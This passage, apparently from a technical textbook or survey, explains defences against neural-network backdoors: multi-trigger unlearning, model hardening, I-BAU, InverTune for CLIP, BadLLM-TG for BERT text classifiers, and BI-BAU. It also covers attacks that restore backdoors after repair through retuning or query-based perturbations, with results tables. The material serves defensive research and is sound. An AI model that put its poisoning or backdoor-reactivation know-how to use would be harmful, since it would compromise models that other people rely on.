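An attacker can plant several triggers that all lead to the same label. A search for the smallest trigger returns only one of them, and retraining against it may leave the others working.

Wang and colleagues planted nine white-square triggers in a traffic-sign network, one in each corner of the image, one on each edge and one in the centre. Each worked on more than 90% of images. One round of searching and retraining removed only one of the nine. Once the network no longer responds to that trigger, a new search has to find another, so they repeated the process. After three rounds, all nine triggers had success rates below 5%.

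Three rounds of unlearning were enough for nine triggers, probably because the squares had the same shape and colour, so teaching the model to ignore a few weakened the rest. Triggers with nothing in common might need a round each. The defender also has to decide when to stop, since a search will usually return some trigger even after the last planted one is gone.

### Hardening against natural triggers

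The same retraining with natural triggers can protect a network that nobody has attacked. This is called model hardening, and it succeeds if an attacker then needs a larger trigger.

The search that generates the triggers makes a large difference. Tao and colleagues hardened a network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, with triggers from three searches. They then measured the smallest trigger for every pair of classes, once with Neural Cleanse and once with DualTanh, their own search for triggers that change few pixels.

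| Triggers used for hardening | Clean accuracy | Average size found by Neural Cleanse | Average size found by DualTanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.15% | 55.11 | 32.83 |
| Universal perturbation | 93.16% | 49.40 | 23.69 |
| Neural Cleanse | 93.45% | 75.77 | 45.57 |
| DualTanh | 94.18% | 122.79 | 83.24 |

Hardening with DualTanh more than doubled the average trigger size on both measures and reduced accuracy the least. Hardening with Neural Cleanse's l1 mask increased trigger size by less. The universal perturbation could change every pixel, but each value by only 3% of its range. Hardening with it made the network more vulnerable to small triggers, perhaps because training against faint changes everywhere does not protect against strong changes in a few places.

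This comparison favours methods that search for sparse triggers, because both measurements rely on the same kind of search. It does not show which hardened network would best resist a faint pattern across the whole image. Tao and colleagues saw similar results on two more datasets and five more networks.

### I-BAU: one optimisation for search and repair

Neural Cleanse finishes its search before it starts to retrain. But retraining changes the network, and with it the trigger that works best. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combine the two steps in one problem, called a minimax:

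min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of H(δ, θ) = (1/n)·Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δ; θ))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ is a change added to all n clean images, and yᵢ is the true label of image xᵢ. The inner step searches for the δ no larger than C that most increases the loss on the true labels. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The method is called Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU).

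The inner step needs no target label because it only pushes the images away from their true labels. In a backdoored network, a change that resembles the trigger is an efficient way to do this for all images at once. The defender therefore runs one search instead of one for each label, and does not have to assume that most labels are clean. However, the search can settle on another universal perturbation unrelated to the backdoor.

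#### The implicit hypergradient

The obvious algorithm computes a universal perturbation δ (the inner step), retrains the network against it (the outer step), and repeats. Zeng and colleagues found this highly unstable over 20 runs. Under standard training theory, the outer step can treat δ as fixed only if the inner step has found the true maximum, which it rarely does.

I-BAU therefore also takes into account how δ would respond to a change in the weights. The slope that it follows, the implicit hypergradient, has two parts:

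∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The first part is the ordinary gradient with δ fixed. The second corrects for the unfinished inner search, and is zero if δ is already at a peak where H no longer changes. To estimate the response of δ, the method uses a result from calculus called the implicit function theorem:

dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

For example, suppose that δ and θ are single numbers and H = θδ − δ²/2. The inner maximum is at δ = θ, where H equals θ²/2, so the correct slope for the outer step is θ. If θ is 2 and the inner search stops early at δ = 1.2, the ordinary gradient is 1.2. The slope ∂H/∂δ is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, and the formula gives dδ/dθ = 1. The correction is the product of these two values, 0.8, and adding it to 1.2 gives the correct slope of 2.

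The correction is exact here because H is quadratic. For a neural network it is an approximation, since the formula applies only where the inner search has reached a stationary point. Zeng and colleagues use it anyway, reasoning that optimisation methods of this kind work even with an inaccurate estimate of curvature. Their proof of convergence assumes convexity, which neural networks generally lack.

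#### Norm and results

The experiments limit the l2 norm of δ to 10. Each inner search starts with δ at zero, follows the gradient uphill, and shrinks δ back to the limit whenever its norm exceeds 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit allows both faint patterns and small patches. For example, δ can shift every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 0.18, or place a white 4 × 4 square on a black corner, which has an l2 norm of 6.9. Zeng and colleagues say that other norms would be easy to substitute.

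On CIFAR-10, the defender had 5,000 clean images, and the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data. In the last row of the table, a single trigger makes the model assign every image to the class after its own, so every label is a target.

| Attack | Success before | After Neural Cleanse | After I-BAU | Clean accuracy, before and after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 98.28% | 8.76% | 12.30% | 84.94%, 83.35% |
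| Blend | 99.78% | 33.96% | 12.96% | 84.82%, 82.30% |
| Smooth, whole-image | 99.24% | 46.88% | 18.30% | 85.34%, 83.46% |
| Trojan Watermark | 99.96% | 6.02% | 3.42% | 84.92%, 83.58% |
| Every label a target | 85.02% | 82.88% | 10.46% | 86.38%, 80.34% |

Neural Cleanse did slightly better on the patch, but I-BAU did much better on the image-wide triggers and when every label was a target. With ten classes, a success rate around 10% is close to chance. The researchers chose which round of I-BAU to report by matching its clean accuracy to that of the best competing method. A defender with a single network could not use this stopping rule.

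When a CIFAR-10 model had seven triggers, each targeting a different label, Neural Cleanse detected none of them. I-BAU cut the average attack success rate from 98.37% to 12.96%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 85.96% to 77.44%. In the same test on traffic signs, the attack success rate after I-BAU was 4.18% and clean accuracy was 99.09%.

I-BAU also needed little data and time. With only 100 clean images, it reduced the success rate of the Trojan Watermark trigger from 99.96% to 4.00%, while Neural Cleanse left it at 99.92%. I-BAU lowered clean accuracy by eight percentage points in this test. For attacks with one trigger and one target label on CIFAR-10, I-BAU took an average of 6.82 seconds to bring the success rate below 20%, compared with 384.92 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

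### InverTune: repairing image-text models

CLIP compares pictures with any text, so it has no fixed list of labels for a defender to scan. *InverTune* narrows the search by adding an untargeted universal perturbation to many images and recording which label becomes more common. In a test on one backdoored model, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidate labels, the share of images matched with the target label, "mushroom", rose by 97 percentage points. The share for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, rose by two points, and no other label gained noticeably.

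InverTune then searches for a mask and a pattern that bring images close to the target text. The search penalises the mask's l1 norm, visible differences from the original image, and large shifts in the model's internal representation of the image.

The repair changes only part of the model:

1. Find the layers whose average activations change unusually strongly when the recovered trigger is present.
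2. In each of these layers, divide the neurons into two groups by how much they respond, and keep the more responsive group.
3. Retrain these neurons so that their activations are the same with and without the trigger, while keeping the model's matches between clean images and texts close to the original ones.

This retraining takes 200 steps and one batch of 64 clean images, although the full method uses 50,000. On ImageNet, it reduced the success rates of six attacks from 80–98% to at most 1.02%. For BadCLIP, an attack designed for such models, the success rate fell from 98.36% to 0.49% and clean accuracy fell from 58.32% to 55.25%.

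To test whether the trigger search was necessary, the researchers also retrained with the universal perturbation from the first step instead of the recovered trigger. Afterwards, BadCLIP still worked on 54.33% of images and a Blended trigger on 89.92%. I-BAU has succeeded with universal perturbations, but its procedure is different. It computes a new perturbation after every update and retrains the whole network, while this comparison used one perturbation and retrained only selected neurons.

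The repair also depends on finding the right label. BadCLIP's success rate after the repair was 0.97% with "agaric" in place of "mushroom", but 78.88% with the unrelated label "bee". An imperfect trigger affected the repair less. When the researchers designed an attack to resist inversion, the recovered trigger worked on only 63.51% of images, but retraining with it still reduced the planted trigger's success rate to 0.01%.

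### BadLLM-TG: using a language model to write triggers

For text, the defender can insert a recovered phrase into sentences and keep their labels, but a trigger may also be a writing style or sentence structure. Searches over individual tokens, such as DBS, do not represent these directly. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to find the pattern and rewrite sentences to include it.

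Their defender has the poisoned training set but does not know which examples are poisoned or which label is the target. This is a considerable advantage over someone who has only downloaded a model. The method uses the data in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the poisoned data and record how its confidence in each example varies early in training. The most common label among the 5% of examples that vary most is the likely target, because networks tend to learn poisoned examples faster.
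2. Show the language model examples with that label and ask it to describe any suspicious patterns.
3. Have it insert the suspected pattern into examples with other labels, and report back how strongly the classifier now predicts the target. The language model revises its instructions and tries again.
4. Add the final pattern to the whole training set without changing any labels, and retrain the classifier on the original and altered texts together.

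After the last step, the pattern appears with every label, so it no longer predicts the target label. The poisoned examples are still in the data, but the correctly labelled ones outnumber them. In one case, the language model flagged the odd abbreviation "cf" in a film review. Inserting "cf" into a clean review changed the classifier's prediction to the target label.

The researchers tested the method on BERT classifiers of film reviews, offensive language and news topics, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write the triggers. The attacks used a rare word, a short sentence, a biblical style or a fixed sentence structure. Across the 12 combinations of dataset and attack, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 93.29% to 14.29%, while the next-best defence reduced it to 27.98%. Without repeated revisions based on the classifier's feedback, the sentence trigger in the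 offensive-language data still worked every time.

BadLLM-TG left more of the backdoor in place than the image methods usually do, with attack success rates of 0.86% to 29.14% after the repair. For the sentence-structure trigger in film reviews, clean accuracy fell from 90.55% to 70.26%, perhaps because rewriting a review's structure can damage its meaning. Simpler defences sometimes did better on rare-word triggers.

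### A definition of complete unlearning

A repaired network can pass a test with the planted trigger and still contain traces of the backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, propose a stricter standard. They compare the repaired network f_repaired with f_clean, a network that learned only the ordinary task. Unlearning is complete if

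f_repaired(x) = f_clean(x)

for clean inputs and for inputs with the trigger. A low attack success rate is not enough to meet this standard. If the target label was "truck" and the repaired network now classifies pictures of cats with the trigger as dogs, the attack success rate is zero but the unlearning is incomplete.

A defender cannot check this directly because they know neither the clean network nor the planted trigger. The definition also compares only outputs, so two networks could satisfy it but differ in how easily further training would restore the backdoor.

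Zhu and colleagues conclude from the definition that retraining should reverse the weight changes that created the backdoor without affecting the ordinary task. The training images should therefore register as normal in a clean network but activate the backdoor in the original one. Their method, BI-BAU, uses the partly repaired network as a stand-in for the missing clean one. It alternates between creating such images and retraining on them with their true labels, and each round should improve the stand-in. One version works without a target label.

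They tested this version and several other repairs on CIFAR-10 networks, giving the defender 5% of the training data. Neural Cleanse reduced the attack success rate to 18.30% or less for six of the eight attacks. It failed on SIG (99.57%) and Narcissus (80.88%), two clean-label attacks that poison only images of the target class. In these attacks the backdoor overlaps with the ordinary features of that class, which also hinders FeatureRE's search. I-BAU left the success rate at 93.62% for SIG, 99.68% for Narcissus and 46.40% for the Blended trigger. The Blended result is far above the 12.96% that Zeng and colleagues reported for a Blend trigger on a different network.

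BI-BAU reduced the success rates of all eight attacks to 4.10% or less. The overlap still lowered clean accuracy on the SIG network, from 88.81% to 78.29%. Average clean accuracy across all eight networks fell from 89.91% to 85.60%.

### Bringing the backdoor back

The researchers then tried to reactivate the backdoors with two attacks. In a retuning attack, someone trains the repaired network for a few more epochs on data that includes a small number of poisoned images. In a query-based attack, the attacker cannot change the network but uses its responses to compute a new perturbation for each image.

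The table gives average attack success rates over ten attacks. SAU is another method that does the search and retraining together, and PAM retrains with triggers from BTI-DBF, the search that isolates ordinary features first. The last row gives the result of repairing the model with the planted trigger itself, which no real defender would have.

| Repair | After repair | After retuning | After query-based attack |
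|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 25.49% | 68.33% | 56.19% |
| SAU | 10.83% | 77.73% | 45.74% |
| PAM | 12.86% | 45.18% | 30.72% |
| BI-BAU, no target label | 3.91% | 12.48% | 5.75% |
| Planted trigger | 0.44% | 10.04% | 1.47% |

BTI-DBF reduced the success rate of a BadNets patch to 5.40%, but retuning restored it to 88.60%. A network always learns something about the trigger from retuning, but Zhu and colleagues report that clean networks strongly resisted the same retuning. The backdoor's quick return suggests that much of it had survived the repair. The test did not include Neural Cleanse or the original I-BAU.

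BI-BAU came close to the ideal repair on average, but not for every attack or network. Retuning raised SIG's success rate to 33.77%, and on a vision transformer it raised a BadNets patch's rate from 3.30% to 54.98%. Even retraining with the planted trigger did not always remove the backdoor completely. It lowered the success rate of Refool, which disguises its trigger as a reflection, to 2.60%, but retuning raised it again to 70.80%.

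### The dispute over complete removal

Zhu and colleagues conclude that BI-BAU removes backdoors almost completely. The TrojAI report, published earlier in 2026, calls removing backdoors without harming normal performance "an unsolved scientific problem". Reese and colleagues accept that repairs can reduce the threat but say defenders cannot be certain a network is clean.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. A success rate of 0.5% shows that one known trigger has almost stopped working on a set of test images. It is weak evidence about untested triggers or the effects of further training. BI-BAU's tests address further training better than most, but they do not overturn the TrojAI conclusion, because they cover only ten known attacks on image classifiers and some backdoors partly returned.

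TrojAI also ran its own repair tests. The evaluators gave each team's program a network, sometimes with a few data samples, without revealing whether the network had a backdoor. They then ran the returned network on withheld images with and without triggers. Programs scored higher for reducing attack success and for preserving normal behaviour, including in clean networks, which a careless repair can damage.

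In a June 2024 round on image classifiers, simple weight pruning left an attack success rate of 24% and reduced clean accuracy to 71% on backdoored networks and 51% on clean ones. A method from the research institute SRI had an attack success rate of 7% and clean accuracies of 96% and 98%, respectively. However, SRI's method leaves the backdoor in the original weights and uses a second network to correct the activations for each input, so anyone who copies those weights without the second network also gets the backdoor.
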